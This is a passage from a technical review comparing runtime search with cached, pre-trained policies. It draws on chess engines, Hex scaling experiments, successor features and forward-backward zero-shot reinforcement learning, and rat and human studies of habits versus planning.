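Imitating a search also has drawbacks. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, point out that visit counts are only a noisy guide to the best move for a player that won't search afterwards, and that such a player reaches different positions from those in the training games. They tried to correct both problems by training the Chessformer network further on games it played against itself without search. Their best version gained only about 17 Elo.

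Their tests on forced checkmates show that a single evaluation is less reliable when the mate is longer. Before the extra training, the network solved 99.9% of mates in one move, 92.6% of mates in three and 58.0% of mates in five. It may find long mates partly because it looks ahead internally, which interpretability researchers have found evidence for. Training on puzzles alone doesn't fix the weakness, because a version that Miłosz and colleagues tuned this way solved more puzzles but lost about 260 Elo in actual play.

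A better network also makes search stronger. Putting Monroe and colleagues' network into the full Leela engine added over 100 Elo at each of three time limits, and Leela versions with such networks later beat Stockfish in several online tournaments. Braun's much smaller network, with 6.3 million parameters, had a rating of 1,658 from its policy alone, 2,456 with 100 simulations per move, 2,925 with 1,000 and 3,251 with 100,000. The first 100 simulations added about 800 points, while going from 10,000 to 100,000 added 137.

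A network with good stored knowledge can beat a weaker network that uses a moderate amount of search. *CHSM8* (2026) reports that ChessLFM, another recent model, gained about 310 Elo from its own search but took 30 times as long per move. Two of the CHSM8 models, using a single evaluation per move, still finished 50 to 70 Elo ahead of it in direct matches. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025) trains a network to predict future play as well as the next move. This network beat an agent that ran 100 simulations per move by 542 Elo.

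At the top, however, the programs that search are still well ahead. In April 2026, according to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026), a leading computer rating list had Stockfish at 3652 and Leela at 3444. (These ratings are on a different scale from the tournament ratings above.)

Search can still help when the objective is fixed, because the positions keep changing. Small errors also matter unusually much in chess, since one bad move can lose a game against an opponent that finds the reply. The gap between search and a cached policy barely mattered for Marino and colleagues' simulated robots, which had no such opponent.

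### What the stored answers cost

Labelling the data for Stockfish's student took 15.3 billion × 0.05 seconds, or about 766 million seconds. Stockfish could choose about 510 million moves in that time, at about 1.5 seconds per move. The student also needs a little time per move, so by the break-even formula it has to play roughly 530 million moves, or 13 million games of 40 moves each, before it has saved as much computing time as the labelling took.

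That is also about the number of positions in the training set, because labelling a position takes the teacher about as long as choosing a move in it. The student therefore has to make about as many decisions as it had training examples before it recovers the time spent on labelling. This estimate leaves out the computation needed to train the network, for which Ruoss and colleagues used 128 specialised chips. It also doesn't account for the student's weaker play.

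For a popular objective, a service the size of Lichess could reach the break-even point of 13 million games in a few weeks, since all 10 million games in the dataset came from one month on Lichess. Even then, the student may not be the best choice. Leela with search took about twice as long per move but rated 559 points higher than the student, while Leela's policy alone took 4 milliseconds and was about as strong as the student.

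If the objective changed, nearly all of this work would be lost. The labels estimate the chance of winning under the normal rules, which is little help to a player trying, say, to force a stalemate. The positions could be reused, but Stockfish or another teacher would have to relabel them. The teacher might also need changes, and safety researchers disagree about how easily Stockfish's search could be adapted to another goal.

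Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues at DeepMind (2020) studied nine variants of chess in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* to see how they would play. Eight of them changed which moves are legal. The ninth changed only the objective, by counting forcing a stalemate as a win instead of a draw. The researchers trained AlphaZero from scratch for every variant, including this one, with 1 million training steps each time and 800 simulations for every move of the training games.

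With the old network, AlphaZero would have scored a stalemate correctly whenever a simulation reached one. But in earlier positions, the network would still have predicted draws where the new rule gives a win, and its policy would have directed the search away from many of the right moves. Unlike A\* with a stale but admissible heuristic, the search would not have been guaranteed to find the best move. The study doesn't show how badly the old network would have done, because it was designed to compare the variants under equal conditions.

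### The exchange rate between training and search in Hex

AlphaZero-style programs can also combine training and search in different proportions. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how much of one can replace the other in Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Jones trained about 200 networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and saved copies at different stages. Jones then tested some of these copies on the 9×9 board with search trees of 1 to 512 positions.

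Training with ten times more computation cut the search computation needed for the same playing strength by a factor of about fifteen, until the search tree had shrunk to a single position. Jones had expected that gaining strength through search would take much less computation than gaining it through training, because search has to improve only one decision while training has to improve decisions across all the positions that might come up.

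The exchange rate is a ratio, so whether more training is worth the cost depends on how many moves the program will play. Suppose three programs are equally strong. The first needs 100,000 units of computation for training and 450 for each move's search, and each of the others uses ten times more training and fifteen times less search than the one before. Their total costs are:

| Training | Search per move | 100 moves | 10,000 moves | 1,000,000 moves |
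|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 450 | 145,000 | 4,600,000 | 450,100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 30 | 1,003,000 | 1,300,000 | 31,000,000 |
| 10,000,000 | 2 | 10,000,200 | 10,020,000 | 12,000,000 |

The program with the least training uses the least total compute when an objective lasts 100 moves, but the most heavily trained program does when it lasts a million.

In general, let $T$ be the training cost, $c$ the search cost per move and $N$ the number of moves. Jones's rate means that $c = kT^{-a}$, where $k$ is a constant that depends on the desired strength and $a = \log_{10} 15 \approx 1.18$. The total cost is

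$$T + N k T^{-a}$$

and it is lowest when $T = aNc$. The cheapest plan therefore spends about 54% of all computation on training and 46% on search, however long the objective lasts, until search reaches its minimum. If the objective lasts 100 times longer, the best plan uses about 8 times more training and 12 times less search per move. A longer-lived objective thus shifts the balance gradually, with no sudden switch from search to cache.

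This calculation assumes that the program trains from scratch for each new objective. If the program could reuse some of the old network, the calculation would overstate how much training a change requires. The rate may also differ in other games. Hex on a 9×9 board is simple enough that Jones's program learned to play almost perfectly in about three hours on one graphics card, whereas Braun's chess program was still gaining strength at 100,000 simulations per move.

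### Dividing a fixed budget between planning and learning

Search also uses the largest share of compute in training AlphaZero, since producing each training position usually takes hundreds of network evaluations. Anyone with a fixed amount of compute has to decide whether to search a few positions deeply or many positions briefly.

In *Think Too Fast Nor Too Slow*, Moerland, Deichler and colleagues (2020) varied the number of simulations an AlphaZero-style algorithm ran before each real step. They used three simulated control tasks, each with a fixed total time of between 500 seconds and 270 minutes: balancing a pole on a cart, driving a weak car up a hill and steering a car to a ball. The best numbers of simulations were 8, 32 and 32 respectively, so a moderate amount of search beat both very little and a lot on every task.

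The steering task shows why. With 128 simulations per step, the agent finished only 93 practice runs, which gave it too few examples to learn from. With 16, it finished 750 but settled on a worse policy early, probably because such short searches gave unreliable targets. With 32, it finished 332 and did best. The experiment used only three repetitions per setting, so the exact numbers are less certain than the general pattern.

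Network size and training time trade off in a similar way. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) reports that for AlphaZero on Connect Four and Pentago, given the same amount of computation, a larger network whose training stops long before it has finished improving beats a smaller one trained to its limit.

Braun's chess experiments show that a search setting that works well for playing does not necessarily work well for training. With a fixed network, increasing the search from 200 to 1,600 simulations per move raised the program's score against the same opponent from 32% to 75%. During training, Braun started with 300 simulations, when quick games were more useful, and raised the number in stages to 800.

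Braun also tried searching difficult positions more and easy ones less. With about the same total computation, this produced move choices closer to those of a very deep search, but networks trained on them ended up roughly 60 to 100 Elo weaker than networks trained with the ordinary method. This may be because the easy positions got so little search that the results mostly repeated what the network already predicted, leaving it little to learn from them.

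## Policies and value functions built for many rewards at once

Reinforcement learning researchers can split a value function into predictions of which states the agent's behaviour will lead to and the reward for each state, much as route planners separate the map from the travel costs. The agent stores the predictions, so when the reward function changes, it can reuse them and update only the rewards.

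### Predicting visits instead of rewards

Peter Dayan described the simplest version, the *successor representation*, in 1993. Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, define it for a policy $\pi$ as

$$M^{\pi}(s, s^{+}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\, \mathbb{1}\{s_t = s^{+}\} \,\middle|\, s_0 = s\right]$$

The term $\mathbb{1}\{s_t = s^{+}\}$ is 1 if the agent is in state $s^{+}$ at step $t$ and 0 otherwise. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later visits count for less. $M^{\pi}(s, s^{+})$ is therefore the expected discounted number of future visits to $s^{+}$ for an agent that starts in $s$ and follows $\pi$.

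The value of a state is the expected sum of discounted rewards. Grouping those rewards by the state in which the agent collects them gives

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} r(s_t)\right] = \sum_{s^{+}} M^{\pi}(s, s^{+})\, r(s^{+})$$

so the value under any reward function is a weighted sum of stored numbers.

One policy on the five-by-five grid goes right in the first four columns and up in the fifth. From the bottom left corner, the agent reaches the bottom right corner after four steps and the top right corner, where the trip ends, after eight. With $\gamma$ = 0.9, the stored entries for these two corners are 0.9⁴ = 0.66 and 0.9⁸ = 0.43. Multiplying an entry by the reward in that corner gives the reward's contribution to the policy's value, without any new learning. A reward of 10 contributes 6.6 in the bottom right corner and 4.3 in the top right.

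The entry for the centre cell is 0 because the policy never passes through it from that corner. A reward of 10 in the centre therefore appears worthless, although the agent could get there in four steps. Comparing the neighbouring cells doesn't help, since the old policy misses the centre from both. The successor representation gives the value of old behaviour under a new reward, which can be a poor guide to the best new behaviour. It also mixes the world model with the policy. If somebody builds a wall, the agent has to relearn every entry whose route the wall blocks, whereas a world model needs corrections only for the cells next to the wall. Psychologists have tested the successor representation as an account of how people adapt to changed rewards.

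### Two stored policies and a new set of prices

A table of visits to every state is impractical for a robot with continuous joint angles. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, replaced states with a short list of features $\phi$ and assumed that the reward for each step is a weighted sum of them, $r = \phi^{\top} w$. The *successor features* of a policy are the discounted totals of each feature that it will collect:

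$$\psi^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} \phi_{t}\right], \qquad Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \psi^{\pi}(s,a)^{\top} w$$

Here $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards. The weights $w$ specify the objective, and the agent can replace them without changing $\psi$.

To get new behaviour out of old predictions, Barreto and colleagues store successor features for several policies and choose the action

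$$\pi(s) \in \arg\max_a \max_i \psi^{\pi_i}(s,a)^{\top} w$$

For each action, the agent predicts the total reward from taking that action and then following each stored policy. It picks the action with the highest predicted reward. This method, called *generalized policy improvement*, provably does at least as well as every stored policy when the predictions are exact. It can do better than all of them because it can follow different policies in different states.

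Suppose a truck leaves a depot to collect scrap metal and glass. The features are the kilograms of each material collected, and the weights are the prices per kilogram. The west road leads to 10 kg of metal and the east road to 10 kg of glass. The north road leads to a junction with three yards. One has 8 kg of metal, one has 8 kg of glass, and one has 7 kg of each. The trip ends at the first pickup and is short enough to ignore discounting.

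The agent has learned one policy for a time when only metal had a price and another for a time when only glass did. The metal policy drives west, but it would choose the metal yard if it were ever at the junction. The glass policy drives east and would choose the glass yard. Their successor features at the depot, in kilograms of metal and glass, are:

| Stored policy | West | East | North |
|---|---|---|---|
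| Metal | (10, 0) | (0, 10) | (8, 0) |
| Glass | (10, 0) | (0, 10) | (0, 8) |

Now metal sells for 0.2 per kilogram and glass for 1. West is worth 2, east is worth 10, and north is worth 8 with the glass policy or 1.6 with the metal policy. The agent drives east and earns 10, the most any trip could earn.

Then the price of metal rises to 1, the same as glass. West and east are each worth 10, and north is worth 8 under either stored policy, so the agent drives west or east and earns 10, although going north to the mixed yard would earn 14. Generalized policy improvement evaluates each next action as if a stored policy chose all the later ones, and both stored policies go from the junction to the wrong yard. If the truck started at the junction, the agent would choose the mixed yard, because going there would be one of the next actions it compared. A search over the truck's five possible trips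 would find the best one immediately.

Barreto and colleagues also bounded this kind of loss. If each stored policy is optimal for its own weights $w_j$, and the predicted values are off by at most $\epsilon$, the agent loses no more than

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\left(\phi_{\max} \min_j \lVert w - w_j \rVert + \epsilon\right)$$

under new weights $w$, where $\phi_{\max}$ is the largest size of the feature vector. In the example, the first set of prices is at a distance of 0.2 from the glass policy's weights, while the second is at a distance of 1 from both policies' weights. The guarantee is often loose, since the factor in front is already 40 when $\gamma$ is 0.95. It does suggest a way of managing memory, which is to store a new policy only when the new weights are far from all the old ones.

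In one experiment, an agent crossed four rooms to a goal and picked up objects of three classes on the way. The rewards for the classes changed every 20,000 steps, giving 250 tasks in all, and the agent had to estimate the new reward weights from the rewards it received. It collected more than twice as much reward per task as a competing method that also reused old policies, and that method collected about twice as much as ordinary Q-learning.

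In another experiment, a simulated arm trained on 4 of 12 target positions also improved on the other 8. The experimenters had made this easier by using the distances to all 12 targets as features, so the agent could already represent the rewards for the untrained targets.

### Networks that take the objective as an input

A *universal value function* avoids the list of stored policies by taking the objective as an extra input. When every objective is a goal state $g$, one network can estimate $Q(s,a,g)$ for all of them, and on the grid it would replace the 25 arrow tables. A general reward function is harder to use as an input because it assigns a number to every state. Di Ventura and colleagues describe one solution, a transformer that takes a sample of states with their rewards and compresses them into a short vector. Two different reward functions can be compressed to the same vector,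 and the network then gives the same estimates for both, even if they require different behaviour.

*Universal successor features* combine this idea with Barreto's. A single network learns $\psi(s,a,w)$, the features that the best policy for weights $w$ would collect. If the truck's network were trained on many pairs of prices, including some where metal and glass cost about the same, it could learn the trip to the mixed yard. The truck could then choose that trip without comparing stored policies. However, one network has to approximate the whole range of policies, and someone still has to choose the features.

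### Turning a reward into a vector

Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, proposed learning the features together with the policies. Their *forward-backward representation* labels each policy with a vector $z$ and trains two networks, $F$ and $B$, so that

$$M^{\pi_z}(s,a,s^{+}) \approx F(s,a,z)^{\top} B(s^{+})\,\rho(s^{+})$$

where $\rho(s^{+})$ is the share of the training data in state $s^{+}$. Roughly, $F$ describes the future of an action under policy $z$, and $B$ describes how a state can be reached. Training uses only observed transitions and no rewards from any task. Substituting the product into the weighted sum for the value gives

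$$Q_r^{\pi_z}(s,a) = F(s,a,z)^{\top} z_r, \qquad z_r = \sum_{s^{+}} \rho(s^{+})\, B(s^{+})\, r(s^{+})$$

By definition, the policy with label $z$ always takes the action with the highest $F(s,a,z)^{\top} z$. If the agent sets $z = z_r$, this quantity is the policy's own value function for the new reward. The policy then always takes the best action according to its own values, so it is optimal. With exact $F$ and $B$, this works for every bounded reward function.

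Someone who wants a new behaviour therefore proceeds as follows:

1. Take a sample of states from the training data and compute the new reward for each.
2. Multiply $B(s)$ by the reward for each state, and average the results to get $z_r$.
3. Run the policy with $z_r$ as an input.

Suppose a robot's data come equally from a kitchen, an office and a hall, and training has set $B$ to (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1) for these rooms. If the reward is 2 in the kitchen, −1 in the office and 0 in the hall, averaging reward times $B$ over the data gives $z_r$ = (2, −1). To reach a single goal state, the user can skip the averaging and set $z$ to the value of $B$ at that state. To have the robot avoid other states, the user can subtract a constant multiple of their $B$ values from $z$.

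The procedure resembles the three phases of a customizable route planner. Training $F$ and $B$ is the preprocessing, computing $z_r$ is the customization, and each decision is a query that takes one pass through a network. The main difference is that the route planner's answers are exact for any weights, while two short vectors can only approximate the successor representation of a large environment.

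With the robot's vectors, a reward of 1 in the kitchen, 1 in the office and −3 in the hall gives $z_r$ = (0, 0), the same as no reward at all, because two numbers can't describe every reward function on three rooms. Touati and Ollivier write that the method treats any reward uncorrelated with $B$ as zero. In their experiments, about 100 dimensions were enough for navigation, although rewards close to each other tended to blur together.

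### Humanoids that respond to new rewards

Researchers call this problem *zero-shot reinforcement learning*. After pre-training, the agent has to handle a new reward with no further training, no planning and little other computation. An agent built for this is often called a *behavioural foundation model*. According to *A Survey of Behavior Foundation Model* (2025), the term first appeared in work on agents that could imitate a behaviour immediately after seeing a few demonstrations.

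Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, applied the forward-backward method to a simulated human body with 23 movable parts. Random exploration is of little use here because the body mostly falls over. A finite vector also doesn't determine which of the countless possible policies the network should learn well. They therefore added a large collection of human motion recordings. A second network learned to distinguish the policies' movements from the recorded ones, and the policies got a bonus when it couldn't. The resulting model, Meta Motivo, converts a reward function, a pose to reach or a motion to follow into a vector $z$. It was competitive with methods trained for individual tasks and outperformed earlier zero-shot methods and the planning-based methods in the comparison.

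*BFM-Zero* (2025) extended the approach to a real humanoid robot, the Unitree G1. The policy trained in simulation with randomised physics, and the robot then tracked motions, reached goals and maximised rewards without retraining. Its objective can change with each prompt, but this doesn't favour search as long as the new objectives resemble those the policy has learned to optimise.

### How well the methods score

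Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026), in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, compared seven methods on ten groups of tasks. They also introduced a simpler variant, one-step FB. In the original method, $F$ and $B$ depend on the policies and the policies depend on $F$, so training chases a moving target. One-step FB instead predicts the future visits of the single policy that collected the data and then improves on that policy by one step for each reward. In the table, the first three rows give average total reward, with a maximum of 1,000 per task, and the last two give success rates in percent:

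| Tasks | Forward-backward | One-step FB | Best of the five other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker | 400 | 379 | 619 |
| Cheetah | 271 | 378 | 187 |
| Four-legged robot | 246 | 645 | 546 |
| Ant in a large maze | 25 | 30 | 34 |
| Arm moving one cube | 2 | 3 | 30 |

One-step FB is not guaranteed to find the best policy, even with perfect training, for the same reason that the truck missed the mixed yard. It still beat the original method in eight of the ten groups, which suggests that unstable training hurts the original more than the restriction to one step hurts the variant. A test with only three states is consistent with this, although the variant had a different and easier target. After 100,000 training steps, the original's predictions still had clear errors, while the variant's errors had fallen below one in a million after 40,000.

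HILP did best on the maze and the cube. It learns features whose distances reflect the number of steps between two states, which suits tasks with a single goal. Zheng and colleagues suspect that their own method did poorly on the maze and the cube because a reward in only one place reduces $z_r$ to the $B$ vector of a single state.

Comparisons across papers are much less reliable than comparisons within one. On four tasks with the four-legged robot, the forward-backward method averaged 246 in Zheng and colleagues' paper, 441 in *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues, 2026), and 554 in *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction Is a Strong Baseline for Behavioral Foundation Models* (Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues, 2026). These differences are larger than most of the improvements the papers report.

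Jajoo and colleagues tested whether good features need complicated training. Their network learns features by predicting its own features up to five steps ahead, with a penalty that stops the features of different states from becoming alike. Universal successor features built on these learned features scored an average of 613 on the four-legged robot, against about 171 with features from an untrained network. On 45 tasks with the simulated humanoid, the method was competitive overall but uneven. It beat a model whose features were trained through live interaction on some tasks, such as raising the arms, but every method with pre-trained features did worse than that model on crawling.

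*TD-JEPA* (Bagatella, Pirotta and colleagues, 2025) trained separate features to describe the robot's situation and its tasks, since controlling joints requires details that a goal such as "reach the far room" doesn't. Across 65 tasks, it matched or beat the leading alternatives, and its advantage was clearest when the agent saw only camera images.

### Which new rewards are out of reach

Zheng and colleagues proved that an exact forward-backward representation needs at least as many dimensions as there are pairs of states and actions. That is 100 for the small grid and infinitely many for a robot with continuous joint angles. With any fewer, the predicted values for some rewards can be arbitrarily far off. This is a worst case, and the rewards people actually want may be easier. Touati and Ollivier suggest training $B$ only on the part of the state that matters for rewards. In Ms. Pac-Man,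 they used only the character's position, so the vector didn't have to describe the rest of the screen.

Avoiding the middle column of the grid is easy to express as a negative reward in five cells, but some objectives don't fit the framework, however large the vector. If the agent must visit two marks in a given order, the reward for reaching the second depends on whether it has already been to the first. The designer would have to add that information to the state before training.

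Training data also limit these methods. Jeen found that the forward-backward method overestimates the value of actions missing from its data, and that its predicted values rise as the dataset gets smaller and less varied, even though the resulting policies do badly. In one test, Jeen removed every leftward move from the data and asked for policies that reached two different goals. The standard method reached neither goal, but a version that lowers the values of missing actions reached both by combining moves in the data.

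Di Ventura and colleagues measured where different methods lose accuracy in a four-room grid with 104 cells, small enough to compute every error exactly. Adding features let successor features represent more rewards, but a fixed set of stored policies covered less of the larger space. Universal successor features had no such gap between policies, but their network approximated each policy less accurately. The forward-backward method's largest error came from compressing the successor representation into short vectors. All three had similar total error.

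### Searching over policies instead of actions

Even when the network has learned a good policy for a reward, the averaging formula may not select it. The average gives most weight to states that are common in the data, but the states that matter for a task may be rare. Asadulaev and colleagues therefore use the formula's vector only as a starting point and search for a better one.

Their method, ZOL, improves $z$ by gradient ascent. For each candidate, it uses $F$ and $B$ to estimate how much more or less often that policy would visit each recorded situation than the original data did. Weighting the recorded rewards by these ratios gives an estimate of what the policy would earn:

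$$J(z) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[\,w_z(s,a)\,(r(s,a) - \bar{r})\,\big], \qquad w_z(s,a) \approx (1-\gamma)\, \bar{F}(z)^{\top} B(s,a)$$

Here $\bar{F}(z)$ is the average of $F$ over starting situations and $\bar{r}$ is the average reward. Penalties keep $z$ near its starting point and prevent extreme ratios. Earlier methods for adjusting $z$, LoLA and ReLA, had to try out policies in the environment, but ZOL needs only the stored data and networks.

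This is a form of runtime search over whole policies. It runs once per objective instead of once per decision, so the robot can still act quickly afterwards. It can only select among behaviours that the network already encodes. Di Ventura and colleagues distinguish this from planning, which can put together new behaviours, and note that it is unclear how much a method can search and still count as zero-shot.

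On 16 simulated control tasks, ZOL raised the average score about 6%, from 592.5 to 627.2. LoLA scored 616.9 and ReLA 585.8. Most of the gains came from a few tasks. For example, a cheetah's running score rose from 125 to 190, while a walker's rose only from 454 to 456. On eight harder navigation and manipulation tasks, the average success rate rose from 45% to 47%, but the success rate fell on three of the five mazes.

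Unlike the chess programs, ZOL tended to do worse when it searched for longer. Its predictions are only approximate, so each extra optimization step raises the chance of finding a vector whose estimated score is too high.

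## Rats and people after a reward changes value

Rats and people seem able both to search and to reuse cached answers, so psychologists can study when an individual does each. They call an action *goal-directed* if it depends on the current value of its expected result, and *habitual* if it doesn't. Many psychologists use reinforcement learning to explain the difference, with goal-directed actions coming from runtime search ("model-based" control, or planning) and habits from cached values ("model-free" control).

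### Outcome devaluation

Adams and Dickinson developed the standard test for habits in the early 1980s. As de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, describe it, the procedure has three steps:

1. The researchers train a hungry rat to press a lever for food pellets.
2. Away from the lever, they make the pellets unattractive, either by letting the rat eat its fill or by pairing the pellets with a drug that causes nausea.
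3. They return the rat to the lever and count how often it presses. No pellets arrive during this test.

No pellets arrive during the test, so the rat can't learn from it that pressing now leads to something it doesn't want. A rat that plans presses less anyway, because it predicts that pressing will deliver pellets and it no longer wants them. A cached value is a number attached to the lever, with no record of which food the lever delivers, so getting sick in another cage can't lower it. A rat that relies on the cached value keeps pressing, as the agent on the grid keeps following its old arrows.

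After moderate training, rats press less for the devalued food. After extensive training, they keep pressing, which suggests that control has passed from planning to a cache. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, review two exceptions. Extensively trained rats still adjust if they have learned two different actions for two different foods. They also seem to adjust how much they go to the food tray, the last action before the reward, though the evidence for this is more limited.

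If rats lose the dopamine supply to the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain, their pressing stays sensitive to devaluation even after extensive training. Damage to the prelimbic cortex, near the front of the brain, has the opposite effect and makes even moderately trained rats insensitive. Each system can apparently take over when the other fails, which is good evidence that rats have both.

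Extensive training can produce habits in rats, but it doesn't always do so, and the effect of training is irregular. Iguchi (2017), in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, trained groups of 10 or 11 rats for 2, 8 or 16 days and found that only the 8-day group was sensitive to devaluation. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* (2022), rats that had worked for alcohol in at least 100 sessions still pressed less after free access to it.

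### How a brain might choose between planning and caching

Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed that the brain uses whichever system has the less uncertain estimate of an action's value. In their model, each system has a probability distribution over the value of pressing the lever. If planning gives a mean of 0.8 with a variance of 0.02 and the cache gives a mean of 0.6 with a variance of 0.03, the animal uses the planning estimate because its variance is lower.

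The two systems are uncertain for different reasons. The cache learns slowly because it updates the lever's value from the stored value of the next step, which has to become accurate first. Planning uses each observation immediately to evaluate every action that could lead to the observed outcome. But a brain can't search perfectly, so the model adds some error for each step of search. Both systems also discount old observations because the task may have changed, so neither becomes completely certain.

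In simulations, planning gave more certain value estimates early in training. With more experience, the cached estimate became the more certain one for the lever press, which takes two steps of search to evaluate. Planning still gave more certain estimates for going to the food tray, which takes one step, and for tasks with two actions and two foods, where the animal has fewer observations of each. This matches the rat results, although the researchers designed the model to explain them.

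The model also predicts that unexpected changes in a task will favour planning, because they leave the animal with fewer relevant observations. A short-lived objective may therefore provide too little experience to make a cached policy accurate, and too few decisions to justify the effort of building it.

In *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* (2011), Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray propose a rival theory in which the main drawback of planning is the time it takes. An animal that stops to plan loses the rewards it could have collected in the meantime by acting on cached values. It should therefore plan only when better information is likely to gain it more reward than it loses through the delay, which is often the case early in training. Once the cached values are accurate, planning rarely improves the choice, so the animal stops planning and becomes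 insensitive to devaluation.

### The two-step task

In *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) designed a task to measure planning and caching in people over many choices, with options whose value changed all the time. Seventeen people played 201 rounds each. A round began with a choice between two symbols, here labelled A and B. A usually led to a red screen and B to a blue one, but each led to the other screen 30% of the time. The player then chose between two more symbols, each with its own chance of paying money that drifted slowly over the rounds.

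The informative rounds are those with a rare transition. Suppose a player chooses A, lands on the blue screen and wins. A player who relies on cached values becomes more likely to choose A again, because A led to a win. A player who plans becomes more likely to choose B, because the win makes the blue screen more attractive and B leads there more often. If the best blue symbol seems to win 60% of the time and the best red one 50%, A is worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53 and B is worth 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57.

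People used both cached values and planning. Winning made them more likely to repeat their first choice, but the effect depended on whether the transition had been common or rare. When the researchers fitted a mixture of the two methods to each player's choices, the median weights were 61% for cached values and 39% for planning. Signals in the ventral striatum, which many researchers had associated with cached values alone, reflected both methods in similar proportions to those in the players' choices. The two systems therefore look less independent than the rat studies suggest.

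The percentages depend on the assumption that players understood the task, which da Silva and Hare (2020) disputed in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*. A player who plans with a mistaken idea of the rules can look like someone who relies partly on a cache. To address doubts that the task involves cached values at all, Ding scanned many players for a Caltech thesis and found signals of both kinds of learning in the striatum.

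Miller, Ludvig and colleagues doubt that a cached value is the same thing as a habit. Cached values depend on past rewards, while a habit in the everyday sense may be simple repetition. In the 2011 data, players tended to repeat their first choice whether or not it had been rewarded. *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* (2025) models this tendency with a counter that goes up by one each time a person takes an action. As the bias grows, people may appear to be weighing whether planning is worth the effort, even if they are only repeating past actions.

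### Faster changes and noisier rewards

Simon and Daw (2011), in *Environmental statistics and the trade-off between model-based and TD learning in humans*, came closest to testing whether frequent changes favour planning. They first worked out when planning should help. Suppose an action leads to one of two places with equal probability, and the rewards there differ by $d$. A planner keeps a separate estimate for each place and averages them. A cache stores one number for the action, and the rewards used to update it vary with the place reached, even when neither place's reward has changed. The cache must average over more trials to smooth out this variation, so it is slow to reflect a real change.

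Let $\sigma$ be how much the action's true value typically drifts per trial and $\varepsilon$ the size of the random noise in each observed reward. With the best possible learning rates, the variances of the two estimates are

$$U_{\text{plan}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sigma^2 + \sigma\sqrt{\sigma^2 + 4\varepsilon^2}\right), \qquad U_{\text{cache}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sigma^2 + \sigma\sqrt{\sigma^2 + 4\varepsilon^2 + d^2}\right)$$

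For $d$ = 1, this gives:

| Drift σ | Noise ε | Variance with planning | Variance with a cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.055 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.105 | 0.117 |

Planning helps most when rewards change fairly fast and each observation is reliable. It helps less when values drift slowly, because both estimates are then good enough, and when observations are very noisy, because both are then poor. Its advantage also shrinks when rewards change too fast to track. Simulations on random tasks with eight states showed the same pattern.

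The experiment used a rotating disc with four positions. At each position, a player pressed left or right, received between zero and five coins, and usually moved to the neighbouring position on that side. Each player made 500 choices with a fixed combination of drift and noise. Simon and Daw analysed 50 players after excluding five who pressed the same button almost every time.

To separate the two methods, they compared two rewards that might influence a choice. One was the reward that had followed the last time the player was at the same position, which is what a cache learns from. The other was the latest reward seen at the position where the action normally leads, which is what a planner would look up. The influence of each changed as follows:

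| Condition | Influence of cached values | Influence of planning |
|---|---|---|
| Faster drift | lower (p = 0.00005) | no clear change (p = 0.50) |
| More noise | no clear change (p = 0.32) | lower (p = 0.035) |

This supports the hypothesis only in a relative sense, because faster change made people rely less on cached values but didn't clearly make them plan more. The analysis also covered only the most recent rewards, so a lower learning rate could have been mistaken for weaker reliance on a method. After an unusually large change in a reward, people planned less on the next choice. Simon and Daw suggest that people took large changes as a sign of noise. People also had to discover each change from the coins they received, which is harder than hearing a new destination from a passenger.

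### Planning more when it pays

Planning uses limited mental resources. *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Kool, Cushman and Gershman, 2018) describes an experiment in which people had to remember two numbers during some rounds of the two-step task. Planning had virtually no influence on their choices in those rounds. *Disruption of Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex Decreases Model-Based in Favor of Model-free Control* (Smittenaar, FitzGerald and colleagues, 2013) reports that disrupting activity in the right prefrontal cortex caused a similar shift away from planning.

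If planning takes effort, people should plan more when it increases their winnings more. The original two-step task is a poor test of this because planners win hardly any more than other players. Among 197 players, the correlation between planning and winnings was only 0.10, because the first choice matters little and the payoffs are hard to estimate from wins and losses. Kool and colleagues therefore designed a version in which a given first choice always leads to the same place and rewards vary in size. In that version, the correlation was 0.55 among 184 players.

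In *Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Multiple Reinforcement-Learning Systems* (2017), the same three researchers told players before each round whether its rewards would be five times larger than usual. Players planned more in the high-stakes rounds of the new version, but not in those of the original. They apparently responded to what planning could earn them, not just to the higher stakes. A theory based only on uncertainty doesn't predict this, since multiplying the rewards by five makes neither system more accurate.

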